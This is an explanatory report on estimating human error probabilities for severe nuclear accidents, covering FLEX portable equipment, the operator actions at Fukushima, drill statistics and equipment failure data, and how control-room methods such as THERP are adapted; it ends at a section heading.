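# Estimating human error in severe nuclear accidents without performance data

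## Nuclear risk analysis and the missing human performance data

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of a nuclear risk assessment that covers human actions. Analysts identify the actions on which a plant's safety depends during an accident and estimate how likely the crew is to fail at each one. They can draw on simulator sessions and operating records for ordinary control-room work, but they have almost no data for the worst accidents because very few people have ever had to manage one.

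That gap became a practical problem after the accident at Japan's Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in March 2011. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, ordered every plant to prepare to keep its fuel cool without its normal electricity supply, and the plants bought portable generators and pumps. People have to decide to use this equipment, haul it to the right place, connect it and keep it running. A risk model that includes the equipment therefore needs a probability that people fail to do those things, which nobody had measured.

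### How a risk assessment works

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), known in much of the world as a probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), is a model that combines accident sequences and failure probabilities to estimate how often a plant will suffer core damage or release radioactivity. Analysts begin with an initiating event, such as the loss of power from the grid, and draw an event tree, a diagram that branches at each system the plant needs in response. At each branch the system works or fails, and the operators' actions also help determine the path. Each path is one accident sequence. Some sequences end in a safe recovery and others in a damaged core, as the NRC's public primer, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, explains. Another diagram, the fault tree, traces how each system on the event tree could fail.

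The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, gives an example in which a reactor loses its normal supply of feedwater and five other systems could each make up the loss. Their failure probabilities are 0.95, 0.26, 0.12, 0.32 and 0.28. The core is damaged only if all five fail, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities and gets about 0.003. Multiplying that by how often per year the plant loses feedwater gives the frequency of this sequence. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all such sequences.

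A Level 1 assessment stops at core damage. A Level 2 assessment follows the accident sequences that damage the core through the containment, the structure around the reactor, to estimate how often radioactive material gets out, how much, and when. A Level 3 assessment follows the release into the surroundings and uses weather, population and evacuation to estimate how many people fall ill and how much land becomes contaminated. Each level takes its input from the one before, so an error in Level 1 also affects the estimate of cancer deaths in Level 3.

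Risk analysts traditionally ask what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences are. The NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* adds a fourth question, which is how confident the analysts are in their answers.

### Human error probabilities

Some branches of the tree depend on people. A human failure event is a failure of people to carry out a required action, as the risk model represents it, and the human error probability (HEP) is the probability that a defined action fails in a defined context. Where records exist, an analyst can estimate it by counting:

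HEP ≈ number of failures ÷ number of attempts

*Applying HRA to FLEX* (Xing, Kichline et al., 2020), an NRC study of portable emergency equipment, cites counts of this kind from maintenance work at German nuclear plants. Workers erred about once in 490 times when operating a circuit breaker under normal conditions, once in 33 when connecting a cable between a test facility and a control cabinet, and once in 7 when transporting fuel assemblies.

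Analysts describe the context of a task through performance-influencing factors, conditions that change the probability of error. Xing and colleagues worked with twelve, including training, familiarity with the scenario, the quality of instructions, missing tools, teamwork, distraction, fatigue and the physical environment. Their effect can be large. A 1990 study that Xing and colleagues cite put the error probability for work at local control stations, outside the main control room, at 0.02 in ideal conditions. With poor controls and scattered work locations, it rose to 0.57, nearly thirty times as high.

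People can also do everything right and still finish too late, so IDHEAS, the family of methods the NRC developed for this work, splits the error probability into two parts. The first is the probability that the time needed exceeds the time available. The second is the probability of cognitive failures, the method's term for errors such as misreading the situation, choosing the wrong response or carrying it out incorrectly.

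There are dozens of methods for producing these probabilities. Cooper and Franklin (2020) note in *Applying HRA to FLEX*, the second volume of the same NRC report, that all but a few take their error probabilities directly or loosely from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). THERP supported the first American reactor risk assessment. If two methods agree because both take their probabilities from THERP, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

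An error in the number carries through to the risk estimate. Suppose the last branch in the feedwater illustration were a human action, and one analyst gave it a probability of 0.28 while another gave it 0.028. The estimated chance of core damage would be 0.3 percent with the first number and 0.03 percent with the second, for the same plant.

### Accidents the designers did not plan for

Regulators license a reactor against a list of design-basis events, which the plant must be able to withstand using its safety equipment, under conservative assumptions. A beyond-design-basis event is more severe than the events on that list. A severe accident is one that damages or melts the core.

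A beyond-design-basis event is one the plant was not designed to withstand. It becomes a severe accident only if it seriously damages the core. For example, a flood that knocks out all the installed generators is beyond the design basis, but no severe accident follows if the crew keeps water flowing over the fuel.

The NRC's main list of reactor definitions has had no entry for "beyond design basis event". The agency proposed one in July 2026 in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, with draft guidance that would sort events by how often their initiating events occur. The proposal would not change the existing treatment of station blackouts. As of August, NRC staff expected to publish the final rule in December 2026.

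Crews work from different documents as an accident worsens. Emergency operating procedures give the control-room crew step-by-step instructions for stabilising the plant and preventing core damage. FLEX support guidelines, which cover the portable equipment, leave room for adaptation, and Xing and colleagues observe that some lack details such as the order for connecting parts. Because these guidelines are separate from the emergency procedures, it can also be unclear who gives orders to the people in the field.

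Once core damage has begun or is imminent, plant staff switch from step-by-step procedures to severe accident management guidelines (SAMGs). These list options with the benefits and harms of each, and the technical support centre, an on-site group of engineers and managers, advises on the choice or directs it. An analyst can check a crew's actions against numbered steps, but it is much harder to say what counts as an error when each option might make something worse.

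### The FLEX programme

The legal basis for the portable equipment is order EA-12-049, which the NRC sent to all power reactor licensees on March 12, 2012. *Issuance of Order to Modify Licenses* (2012) required strategies to maintain or restore core cooling, containment, and spent fuel pool cooling after an extreme external event. An earlier order, issued in February 2002 after the September 11 attacks, was written for local damage to part of one reactor unit. Fukushima showed that a single event could disable several units at once, so the 2012 order required plants to be able to cope with trouble at every unit on the site.

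The response has three phases. In the first, the crew relies on installed equipment. In the second, it moves to portable equipment and supplies stored at the site. In the third, resources from elsewhere sustain cooling indefinitely. The industry had proposed its own version in December 2011 under the name FLEX, short for diverse and flexible mitigation capability, and that name remained in use. Operating plants had to submit their plans by the end of February 2013 and finish within two refuelling cycles of submission or by the end of 2016, whichever came first.

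The NRC later wrote these requirements into its general regulations as section 50.155 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule, *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), took effect on September 9, 2019, and covers applicants for new licences as well as existing licensees. The agency estimated the added cost at only about $110,000 per site, because plants had already done most of the work under the orders.

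None of this automatically called for an error probability, since a plant can buy a pump, write guidelines and train people without estimating how often they would fail. *Incorporating Flexible Mitigation Strategies into PRA Models* (2014), a study by the industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), found that plants often had no obligation to include FLEX in their risk assessments. Many wanted to anyway, because they had paid for extra protection and hoped to receive credit for it, meaning permission to count it as reducing risk. EPRI warned at the time that human reliability might be one of the harder parts of including FLEX.

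Cooper and Franklin report that by 2020 the NRC had added FLEX strategies to all of its own plant risk models. Some utilities had also asked for licence changes that relied on FLEX equipment in more ordinary events, for instance as an extra source of power when the grid fails.

### A blackout with four-hour batteries

This report uses one example throughout, a station blackout in which a single reactor loses power from the grid and from both of its emergency diesel generators. Batteries still power the instruments and controls that the crew needs to keep cooling the core. At this plant, the batteries last four hours.

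The crew has one hour to declare an extended loss of AC power (ELAP), which means deciding that the blackout will outlast the plant's normal ability to cope. The declaration starts the FLEX actions. Workers shed electrical loads, switching off nonessential equipment so that the batteries last longer. Others fetch a portable generator to power the battery chargers and instruments, and a portable pump to supply cooling water. Xing and colleagues describe a generator about as wide as a queen-sized bed and six feet tall, which a truck tows on a trailer from a building outside the plant's fence.

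The one-hour deadline and the four hours of coping time come from the scenario, in which a flood causes the blackout. People work in the cold and dark, around debris, and some routes are under one to three feet of water. Nobody is available to double-check their work, and they last had FLEX training two or three years earlier.

In the feedwater illustration, core damage required five failures in a row. In this example, one failure may be enough, because several actions may all have to succeed. If the declaration, the load shedding, the generator and the pump each had a 5 percent chance of failure, and the failures were independent, the chance that at least one fails would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a late declaration leaves less time for every later action, and a worker who is slow at one task can delay several others.

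### Why the data are missing

The most obvious reason for the missing data is that severe accidents are rare. In its 2012 order, the NRC described the challenges at Fukushima as greater than any that operators had faced at a commercial reactor. Estimating a small error probability takes many observations. If crews performed an action ten times without a failure, the true error probability could still be as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 1 percent would take about 300 attempts without a failure, and there have not been that many extended blackouts at nuclear plants.

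Simulators fill much of this gap for ordinary emergencies, but training sessions seldom continue past core damage because their main purpose is to teach crews how to prevent it. Going further would require a model of a melting core, and the physics is uncertain. A Level 2 analyst has to consider, for example, whether steam generator tubes will rupture and whether the debris can still be cooled. Trainers would also need a standard for judging the crew, which is hard to set when the guidelines offer several options.

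The NRC's SACADA database records unsatisfactory performance by operators in simulator training. It can inform estimates of how often a crew misreads an instrument or picks the wrong response. But much of the work in a severe accident happens outside the control room. Control-room simulators don't include tasks such as reversing a trailer or dragging a hose through floodwater, so they provide no error rates for them.

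FLEX training could in principle supply data on human performance, but sessions are years apart. A team that practises once every three years produces ten attempts in thirty years. Xing and colleagues add that some of the training may involve no hands-on practice, and that plants first validated their strategies with a freshly trained "A team". Those validation results may overstate how well a crew would perform several years later.

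Analysts get little data even from the training that does take place, because as of 2020 no system collected its results. Xing and colleagues considered gathering operator performance data systematically and concluded that it would take years and that no infrastructure existed to do it. The plants' validation exercises produced timings, but for another purpose. Cooper and Franklin point out that these times may be conservative, may cover work on several units when most risk models cover one, and may rest on a different definition of success from the risk model's, which is based on outcomes such as core damage.

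Even if someone collected all the data, results from different plants might not belong in one pool. Some plants keep the portable generator in position, while others tow it in from outside the fence. The experts whom Xing and colleagues consulted found their estimates very sensitive to small changes in how they specified the scenario or the action. A hundred deployments at a hundred different plants might be closer to a hundred single observations than to one sample of a hundred.

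The last difficulty would remain even with perfect records. An error rate requires a count of attempts, and a loosely specified action has no clear count. Operating a circuit breaker is a discrete act, so someone can count 490 operations. "Deploy the portable generator" is a long series of acts that varies with the circumstances. If a worker brings the wrong cable, goes back for the right one and still finishes in time, it is unclear whether the action failed and whether it counts as one attempt or two. Decisions under the SAMGs are even harder to count, since a crew may revisit the same choice several times as conditions change.

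Accident studies often have a related weakness. Xing and colleagues cite an analysis of British railway accidents in which safety culture accounted for 19 percent of the contributing factors, unfamiliarity for 15 percent and distraction for 13 percent. An analyst can use those figures to decide which conditions to worry about, but can't derive an error probability from them, because nobody counted the times that staff did the same work without an accident.

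The NRC previously avoided the problem by not estimating the probability of error. Its standard method, SPAR-H, treated the transport, connection and local control of portable equipment as infeasible, on the grounds that procedures could only outline such actions in general terms. Infeasible actions received no credit, which is equivalent to giving them an error probability of 1 in the event tree. In the blackout example, a plant with a generator, a pump and a trained crew would therefore have the same calculated risk as a plant with none of them.

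An error probability of 1 is hard to believe as an estimate, because plants had by then validated that their crews could do the work. A cautious regulator can still defend it as a way of never overstating safety. When the agency wanted a number below 1, it lacked the performance data to estimate one, and Xing and colleagues concluded that expert judgment was the only way to fill the gap.

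## What real accidents, drills and equipment records show

Direct evidence about how people perform in severe nuclear accidents comes from investigations of past accidents, simulator experiments with real crews, drills, and test records for portable equipment. Only the equipment records include both attempts and failures on a large scale, and analysts had to estimate many of the attempts.

### Fukushima Daiichi

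The earthquake struck at about 2:46 p.m. on March 11, 2011, and the tsunami arrived at 3:35. Units 1, 2 and 3 had been running and shut down automatically, but the site lost its external power and almost all its own AC power. A main source for what the operators did next is the *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) by the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations. The Japanese government had set up the committee in May, and by mid-December it had interviewed 456 people.

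Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which cools a reactor without pumps by passing its steam through a tank of water and letting the condensed water flow back. When the unit lost power, fail-safe circuits closed the condenser's valves fully or almost fully, and it seems to have stopped working. The operators assumed that it was running normally. When part of the status display later came back, they began to doubt this and eventually switched the condenser off. The committee thought this decision was "not necessarily incorrect", but the operators did not properly report it to the plant's emergency response centre. Staff there and at the Tokyo headquarters of TEPCO, the plant's owner, had many chances to notice that the condenser had failed, but they went on believing that it worked.

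Without the condenser, Unit 1 urgently needed water from another source, and the crew had to lower the reactor's pressure before that water could get in. The committee concluded that the misjudgment delayed both the water and the venting of the containment, which means releasing steam and gas to keep the pressure from breaking the structure. Workers began pumping in fresh water from a fire engine at about 4 a.m. on March 12, more than twelve hours after the tsunami. Site managers had ordered preparations for venting just after midnight, but with no power, workers had to open one valve by hand and find a portable air compressor to operate another. The containment pressure did not fall until about 2:30 p.m. The reactor building exploded at 3:36 p.m., according to the chronology in the committee's *Interim Report*.

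At 2:42 a.m. on March 13, the operators at Unit 3 shut off a cooling system that was still running, without any assurance that another source of water would work. The system, high-pressure coolant injection, uses the reactor's own steam to drive a pump and needs batteries for its controls. Its turbine had been running below its normal speed range, and the operators worried that the pump was delivering too little water. They had underestimated the risk that the batteries would run down, and they then failed to lower the reactor's pressure enough for the alternative to work. Water did not flow again until 9:25 a.m., six hours and 43 minutes after the shutoff.

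The operators had decided this with a few people in the emergency response centre, and senior managers heard about it much later. The centre's longer-term plan relied on a system that needed power to be restored, and staff there did not prepare fire engines for Unit 3 until the operators reported that their alternative had failed. Elsewhere on the site, workers were taking batteries out of cars to power instruments and relief valves. The Investigation Committee wrote that it was too early to judge whether faster action would have prevented the explosions at Units 1 and 3.

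### Fukushima Daini, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The same tsunami hit Fukushima Daini, a TEPCO plant with four reactors a few miles to the south, and none of its cores melted. Daini's crews generally confirmed that an alternative source of water worked before they switched to it. The committee drew this comparison in *VI. Wrap-up and Recommendations* of its final report and quoted a TEPCO employee on Daini: "Such preparatory actions are the very natural thing to do."

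Daini kept one of its off-site power lines, so its operators could see their instruments, while the operators of Unit 1 at Daiichi worked largely without theirs. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the skill of the crews. Daini is still good evidence that improvised field work can succeed, because its workers laid about nine kilometres of temporary cable to get the cooling pumps running again.

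In March 1979 a relief valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been signaled to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was closed. Another instrument suggested that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency injection that was keeping the core covered, and about half the core melted. Human error had drawn little attention before then, according to *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023), although the NRC's Reactor Safety Study had included operator errors in its event trees in 1975.

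At Chernobyl in April 1986, the crew ran a test at low power with several safety systems switched off. The reactor's design made it very unstable in that state. When the crew pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods at first increased the power instead of reducing it.

These cases are hard to represent in a risk model. At Three Mile Island and at Unit 3, the operators did harm when they deliberately turned down or stopped a working system, for reasons that seemed good to them. An event tree with a branch for "crew fails to start injection" has no obvious place for a crew that starts injection and later stops it.

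The isolation condenser case also shows the risk of counting one group of people as a check on another. Suppose the operators, the site's response centre and the headquarters each had a one in ten chance of missing the condenser's failure. All three would miss it one time in a thousand if they judged independently, but one time in ten if the response centre and headquarters simply adopted the operators' belief.

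Bad instruments make such shared mistakes more likely. Raganelli and Kirwan note in *Can we quantify human reliability in Level 2 PSA?* that even weeks after the Fukushima accident, the instruments there did not give reliable enough readings of the cores and spent fuel pools.

### Why the accidents give no failure rate

The fraction of reactors that melted down at Daiichi and Daini doesn't measure human error, because the tsunami did different damage at each plant and some of the cores might have melted whatever the crew did. The fraction also depends on what is counted. All three reactors running at Daiichi melted down, which makes three out of seven if the four at Daini are included and one out of two if sites are counted instead.

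Counting individual errors is no easier. At Unit 1, an analyst could count one error (everyone believed the condenser was working), three (one for each group that believed it), or one for every missed chance to notice that it wasn't. Switching the condenser off may not have been an error. Six years after the accident, the Science Council of Japan (2017) still listed the condenser's operation, the reasons for stopping injection at Unit 3 and the validity of the venting among the key issues it had investigated.

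Records of successes are missing too, as they were for the British railway accidents. A crew that misreads an instrument and corrects the mistake ten minutes later may leave no public record. An analyst can apply a reliability method to the events at Fukushima, which is a reasonable way to check whether the method can represent what happened. But the resulting probability still comes from the method rather than from observed error rates, and the analyst who chooses it already knows the outcome.

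### What the simulator benchmark tested

Attempts can be counted in a simulator because the experimenter decides what an attempt is. The most relevant experiment is the *International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011), which compared the predictions of human reliability methods with the behaviour of licensed crews in a research simulator at Halden in Norway. Teams of analysts received the same information about each scenario and used different methods to predict which actions would be hard, what would make them hard and how likely the crews were to fail. The crews then worked through the scenarios, and an independent group compared the results with the predictions.

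The second phase covered nine actions after the rupture of a steam generator tube, a leak that lets reactor coolant into the plant's steam system. It used an ordinary version of the accident and a more complex one. The third phase covered four actions after a loss of feedwater.

Raganelli and Kirwan report that misleading instruments significantly affected crews' performance in one benchmark scenario, a result that bears directly on Fukushima. Some methods multiply the error probability when operators get poor feedback from their instruments, by up to 30 in a British method called NARA and up to 50 in SPAR-H. Raganelli and Kirwan report that the benchmark results supported a factor of roughly this size.

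But Bye and colleagues limited the study to events that begin inside the plant while it is running at full power. None of the scenarios reached core melt or involved work with portable equipment. The study also came out six years before the first version of IDHEAS. Good results on the tube rupture give some reason to trust a method for accidents that crews handle from the control room with written procedures, but much less reason to trust it for other accidents.

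### What ten successful drills would prove

Drills at least involve the right equipment. Suppose the crew at the plant with the four-hour batteries has practised connecting its portable generator ten times and succeeded every time. Dividing failures by attempts gives an error probability of zero, which is implausible. Analysts usually use a Bayesian method instead. They start with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each error probability is before any data come in, and update it with the drill results.

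If the analyst knows nothing beforehand, a common choice is the Jeffreys prior, a beta distribution with both parameters set to 0.5. After the update, the mean failure probability is

(failures + 0.5) ÷ (attempts + 1)

For ten successes in ten drills, that gives a mean failure probability of 0.5 ÷ 11, or about 0.045. This estimate is very uncertain, with the central 90 percent of the updated distribution running from about 0.0002 to 0.17. A uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, would give 1 ÷ 12, or about 0.083, from the same drills. That is nearly twice as high, although the two priors are equally defensible ways to represent knowing nothing beforehand.

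Risk models often need much smaller numbers. If the true failure probability were 0.001, a crew would get through n drills without a failure with probability 0.999ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the probability is below 0.001, that figure has to fall to 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

It takes about 3,000 drills in a row without a failure, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 4,700. A hundred plants that each drilled once every three years would need about ninety years to reach 3,000, even if it were valid to pool their results.

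### How a drill differs from the event

Even 3,000 drills would measure performance only in drills. Drills are announced, so participants already know they will need the portable generator. In a real blackout, the crew has to decide within an hour that power is not coming back, while other people are probably telling them it soon will. In a drill at a running plant, nobody can switch off the equipment listed in the load-shedding procedure, because the plant is using it. The participants are also the people who were free that day.

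Planners also leave conditions out of drills because they left them out of the emergency plan. Japan had a centre about five kilometres from Fukushima Daiichi for coordinating the response to a nuclear accident, but nobody had assumed that such an accident would coincide with an earthquake. Damaged roads and heavy traffic made it hard for staff to reach the building. Those who got there ran short of food, water and fuel and lost their communications. They had to leave when radiation rose inside because the building had no air filters. According to the Investigation Committee, a government review had pointed out this weakness in February 2009, but the nuclear regulator had taken no concrete steps to fix it. A drill that began with everyone already in the centre would not have revealed any of these problems.

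Drills can also understate how well people would perform in a real emergency. Hundreds of people may turn up to help and work through the night, as they did at Daini, and they can break rules they would have to follow in a drill. No standard factor converts drill performance into emergency performance, and one can't be derived from ten drills.

### Portable equipment

Data do exist for the machines, because plants start them regularly and record what happens. *FLEX Equipment Data Collection and Analysis* (Degonish, 2022) compiled these records for the Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group, an industry body. Ninety-nine plants reported 794 events up to roughly 2019, and analysts sorted them into failures and non-failures. The equipment failed 158 times in 4,749 starts.

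| Portable equipment | Failures to start / starts | Mean probability of failing to start | Failures while running / hours run | Mean failure rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generator | 67 / 1,549 | 0.0435 | 9 / 937 | 0.0103 |
| Combustion turbine generator | 7 / 226 | 0.0330 | 2 / 134 | 0.0186 |
| Diesel-driven pump | 75 / 2,236 | 0.0338 | 16 / 1,065 | 0.0155 |
| Motor-driven pump | 3 / 475 | 0.0074 | 3 / 224 | 0.0156 |
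| Air compressor | 6 / 263 | 0.0246 | 4 / 160 | 0.0282 |

The diesel generator's mean probability of failing to start is 0.0435, almost the same as the 0.045 for the crew with ten perfect drills, but the generator's estimate is more reliable. The central 90 percent of its distribution runs from about 0.035 to 0.052. Because there are 67 failures on record, the choice of prior hardly matters, and switching to a uniform prior changes the mean only in the fourth decimal place.

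These numbers have weaknesses too. Most plants did not report how many times they had started a machine, so Degonish calculated the number of starts from the date testing began and the interval between tests. The data on running time are weaker still. Linthicum and Powell, in *FLEX Equipment Reliability Data*, explain that tests rarely last more than an hour, yet a risk model may cover a 24-hour generator run. They multiplied the hourly failure rate by 24 and got a failure probability of about 0.25 for the diesel generator and 0.68 for the air compressor. Simple multiplication overstates the probability somewhat. At a constant failure rate, the chance of at least one failure in 24 hours is about 0.22 for the generator and 0.49 for the compressor. But the constant rate is an assumption. A machine with a bad fuel pump may fail in its first twenty minutes, while one with a slow leak may fail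 in its tenth hour, which no half-hour test will catch.

Pooling also hides large differences between plants. At one site, 8 of 28 starts failed, while another had no failures in 104. A conventional chi-squared test rejected a common rate for all sites, with a p-value of about 3 in 10 trillion. That test is unreliable when only one or two failures are expected at each site, so Degonish relied on a Bayesian version, found that a single rate fitted the data adequately, and pooled the sites. The choice is defensible, but anyone who uses the pooled rate of 0.0435 for their own plant's generator should know that one site had a much higher failure rate.

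Some of the failures are also human errors, because the analysts counted a failed start as an equipment failure even if someone had left a switch in the wrong position. A risk model that uses these rates and adds a separate probability that workers set the switches wrongly may count the same mistake twice.

### Borrowing from similar machines

Degonish's 2020 draft used weakly informed priors for types of equipment with too few tests to give useful failure estimates on their own. Where a type had fewer than 50 starts or 100 hours of running, the draft took the industry's failure distribution for a similar installed machine, multiplied its mean by four because portable equipment probably does worse, and widened the distribution to reflect the uncertainty. It then updated the result with the available test data. The NRC noted that this affected 54 of 582 pieces of equipment, or about 9 percent.

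The idea is sensible, because someone who has never tested a particular pump still knows something about pumps. But the less data there is, the more the estimate depends on the borrowed part. The draft had no records for one class of low-pressure diesel pump and gave it a 0.00868 probability of failing to start, exactly four times the 0.00217 for installed pumps. For a medium-pressure class, the draft had records of two pumps at one site, with no failures in 22 starts, and estimated 0.0076. The Jeffreys prior would have given 0.022, about three times as much.

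Reviewers at Idaho National Laboratory, working for the NRC, judged these distributions deficient for use in risk assessments. In *Evaluation of Weakly Informed Priors for FLEX Data*, Gentillon, Atwood and colleagues (2020) found no verifiable justification for the factor of four. They also found a calculation error in the draft, and found that the width of the prior had been adjusted based on the updated result, which uses the same data twice.

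The final version dropped weakly informed priors. Degonish merged the equipment into five larger groups so that each had enough data for the Jeffreys prior or empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the variation between plants.

Other changes to the data mattered at least as much. Gentillon and colleagues had called records from before the FLEX guidelines suspect, and the final version excluded failures from before each site's programme began. Between the draft and the final version, the running time for medium-voltage generators fell from 4,086 hours to 907, while failures fell only from 12 to 9, so failures per hour more than tripled, from about 0.003 to 0.010. The estimate changed this much even though the machines are started on a schedule and failure has an agreed definition, so estimates for people are unlikely to be more stable.

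The factor of four was probably too low for portable generators. The reviewers listed a probability of 0.0029 that an installed diesel generator fails to start, and the final figure for portable ones is about fifteen times as high.

### Use in the field up to 2026

Equipment tests provide some of the most useful evidence about human error. In September 2019, River Bend Station in Louisiana tried to run one of its five FLEX generators, and it stopped within seconds. The vendor investigated and found problems with all five. The two that were supposed to power the battery chargers in an extended blackout had been unable to do so for a long time. The NRC's *FLEX Equipment Design Control, Maintenance, and Testing* (2020) explains that a vendor had fitted new digital control panels that were not equivalent to the old ones, and that the plant had not done a formal engineering review because the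 equipment was commercial grade. The plant was also testing the generators only every three to six months, although their vendor recommended running them every two to four weeks.

The following April, one of the generators tripped when operators used it to start a pump motor. Its circuit breaker still had the factory settings, which could not tolerate the brief voltage drop when a large motor starts. All five generators had this fault, which would have prevented three of them from working as needed. At Clinton Power Station in Illinois, a check in July 2019 found reversed connections that would have made some motors run backwards.

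In the blackout example, a crew could respond correctly and still fail because of a setting left unchanged years earlier. A drill that ends when the cable is connected wouldn't reveal that kind of error. The same error can also disable both the first generator and the spare, so multiplying their failure probabilities as if they were independent would badly underestimate the chance that both fail.

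Plants have used the equipment outside tests, mostly as a precaution. Palo Verde in Arizona connected portable FLEX generators as extra backup while the plant was running, according to the industry blog NEI Nuclear Notes (2016). Ukraine installed six mobile diesel generators for its Zaporizhzhia plant after Fukushima (World Nuclear News, *IAEA experts see tests of generators at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant*). That plant has come closer to needing them than any other. It lost off-site power three times in the first eight days of August 2026 (Rostampour, 2026, *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant*). It lost its only remaining line again on August 20, and Nuclear Engineering International reported that it was running on its emergency diesel generators, the normal backup. The mobile generators are there in case those fail too. The reactors have been shut down since 2022, so their fuel gives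 off far less heat and a crew would have more time than in the four-hour example.

The closest American case was a windstorm on August 10, 2020, with gusts above 100 miles per hour, that damaged all six off-site power sources at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. Both emergency diesel generators worked, and off-site power returned to the safety systems after about 25 hours. Debris began to clog the strainers in the cooling water supply, and operators bypassed one of them. The storm also damaged a building that housed FLEX equipment, though Leech (2022), in *Duane Arnold Derecho*, notes that the equipment inside still worked. After the storm, the staff discussed moving some of it into position but decided not to.

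So the event added no attempts or failures to the record for FLEX, but it did produce a risk estimate that depended heavily on FLEX. The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021), part of a programme that estimates how close real events came to core damage, put the chance of core damage at 8 in 10,000. Without credit for FLEX, it would have been about ten times higher. The analysis gave the operators a 1 percent chance of failing to declare an extended loss of power when they should. According to the NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho*, multiplying the FLEX human error probabilities by five raised the estimated risk by 135 percent, and dividing them by five lowered it by 27 percent.

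## Adapting control-room methods to portable equipment

Analysts first tried to make up for the missing data with error rates they already had. Deploying a portable generator was a new action, but parts of it looked familiar, such as choosing a circuit breaker or plugging in a cable. An analyst could divide the action into small tasks, look up an error rate for each and add the rates.

In 2014, EPRI examined to what extent control-room methods could be applied to portable equipment. Its analysts took the FLEX plans of four plants and some procedures from other plants, split the actions into subtasks, and looked for a matching error rate for each. They considered only methods that American plants already used. More flexible methods depended heavily on expert judgment and took up a lot of plant staff's time.

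### Two old methods

The Cause-Based Decision Tree, which EPRI published in 1992, covers the thinking part of an action. The analyst goes through eight trees, one for each way a crew could miss or misjudge what to do, such as misreading a display or skipping a step in a procedure. Each tree is a short series of questions, for example whether the display is on a front panel, and the answers lead to a probability. The analyst then adds the eight probabilities.

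THERP covers the hands-on part. For each step, the analyst takes a base error rate from a table and adjusts it twice:

step error probability = base rate × stress multiplier × probability that nobody corrects the error

The last term depends on who does the checking. Suppose a checker working independently would miss 2 percent of errors. Under THERP's formulas, that rises to about 7 percent if the person who made the error slightly influences the check, and to 51 percent if the influence is strong.

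Kim, Jung and Park used this approach at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute in *Human Reliability Analysis of the FLEX/MACST Actions deploying Portable Equipment* (2018). In their main case, a team already on site fetches a generator and connects it during an extended blackout. They multiplied most of the base rates by five to account for high stress. The first column of numbers below leaves out their credit for correcting errors, which the second includes.

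| Step | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Order the team to deploy | 0.0060 | 0.0003 |
| Prepare tools and cables | 0.0210 | 0.0015 |
| Select and load the generator | 0.0065 | 0.0021 |
| Tow and unload it | no value | no value |
| Connect it | 0.1050 | 0.0014 |
| Start it and close the breaker | 0.0778 | 0.0010 |
| Total | 0.22 | 0.0062 |

The final estimate is about 1 in 160. Without the credit for correction, it would be about 35 times as high. Most of the difference comes from connecting and starting the equipment, where Kim and colleagues assumed that someone would catch about 99 errors in 100. In the flooded blackout example, nobody is available to double-check the work, so much of that credit would not apply.

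Their table shows towing only as a symbol, and the total excludes it, which has the same effect as assuming that towing never fails. They also lacked proper data for loading or connecting portable equipment, so they used stand-in values. The result, which they described as a rough estimate, is not precise enough for its second digit to mean much.

### Deciding to use the generator

How well existing methods fit the decision to connect a portable generator depends on how the plant wrote its procedure. EPRI compared two possible instructions. Under the first, operators connect the generator if power has not returned within 60 minutes. An analyst can treat this as an ordinary procedure step and use the Cause-Based Decision Tree to estimate the chance that the crew skips or misreads it. Under the second, operators act if "it is judged that AC power cannot be recovered". That wording sets no time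 by which the crew should have acted, and EPRI was not convinced that existing methods could produce a failure probability for it.

Another control-room method, HCR/ORE, uses response times from simulators to estimate the chance that a crew has not acted by a deadline. The simulator crews diagnosed the problem and responded without leaving the control room. A FLEX decision could take much longer because it may involve a discussion with the technical support centre. Some analysts could still use the simulator curves, and EPRI listed this as a stopgap.

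None of these methods covers a deliberate step that no procedure calls for and that makes things worse, such as stopping the injection at Fukushima's Unit 3. EPRI noted that most risk assessments leave out such errors, whether or not FLEX is involved.

In *Modeling of Portable Mitigation Equipment in PRA*, a presentation to the NRC and industry, Presley (2017) reported that EPRI by then judged that adapting existing methods was "adequate for many needs". EPRI planned a workshop where analysts would go through examples and agree on acceptable treatments. For issues that needed more research, they would use consensus values in the meantime. The agenda still included how someone can fail to build a sandbag wall and whether analysts could justify stand-in THERP values.

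*Current Status and Future Plans on Estimation of Human Error Probabilities* (Suh and Kim, 2019) summarises the examples in EPRI's 2018 guidance. EPRI analysed the one-hour declaration of an extended blackout in two versions, one with clear procedures and one that relied on judgment. For this decision, it used the Cause-Based Decision Tree together with a newer tree for delayed action from IDHEAS. For load shedding, deploying a pump and refuelling a generator, it used THERP, whose error rates date from 1983.

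In Japan, managers in an emergency operations facility may make the decision instead of the control-room crew. Nonose, Kirimoto and colleagues at CRIEPI, the Japanese power industry's research institute, adapted the Cause-Based Decision Tree to this setting in *Models and Knowhow for Human Reliability Analysis on Portable Equipment* (2022). They changed the question of whether an indication is available in the control room to whether it is available in the facility. This is a reasonable way to organise the analysis, but it provides no new evidence about how often these managers make mistakes.

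They were more careful about checking, and treated teams inside the facility as one crew reviewing its own work, so an analyst can't count each team as an independent check. The control-room crew can count as an outside check in some situations, though even that may give it too much credit, given the shared mistake about Fukushima's isolation condenser.

### Loading, towing and clearing a path

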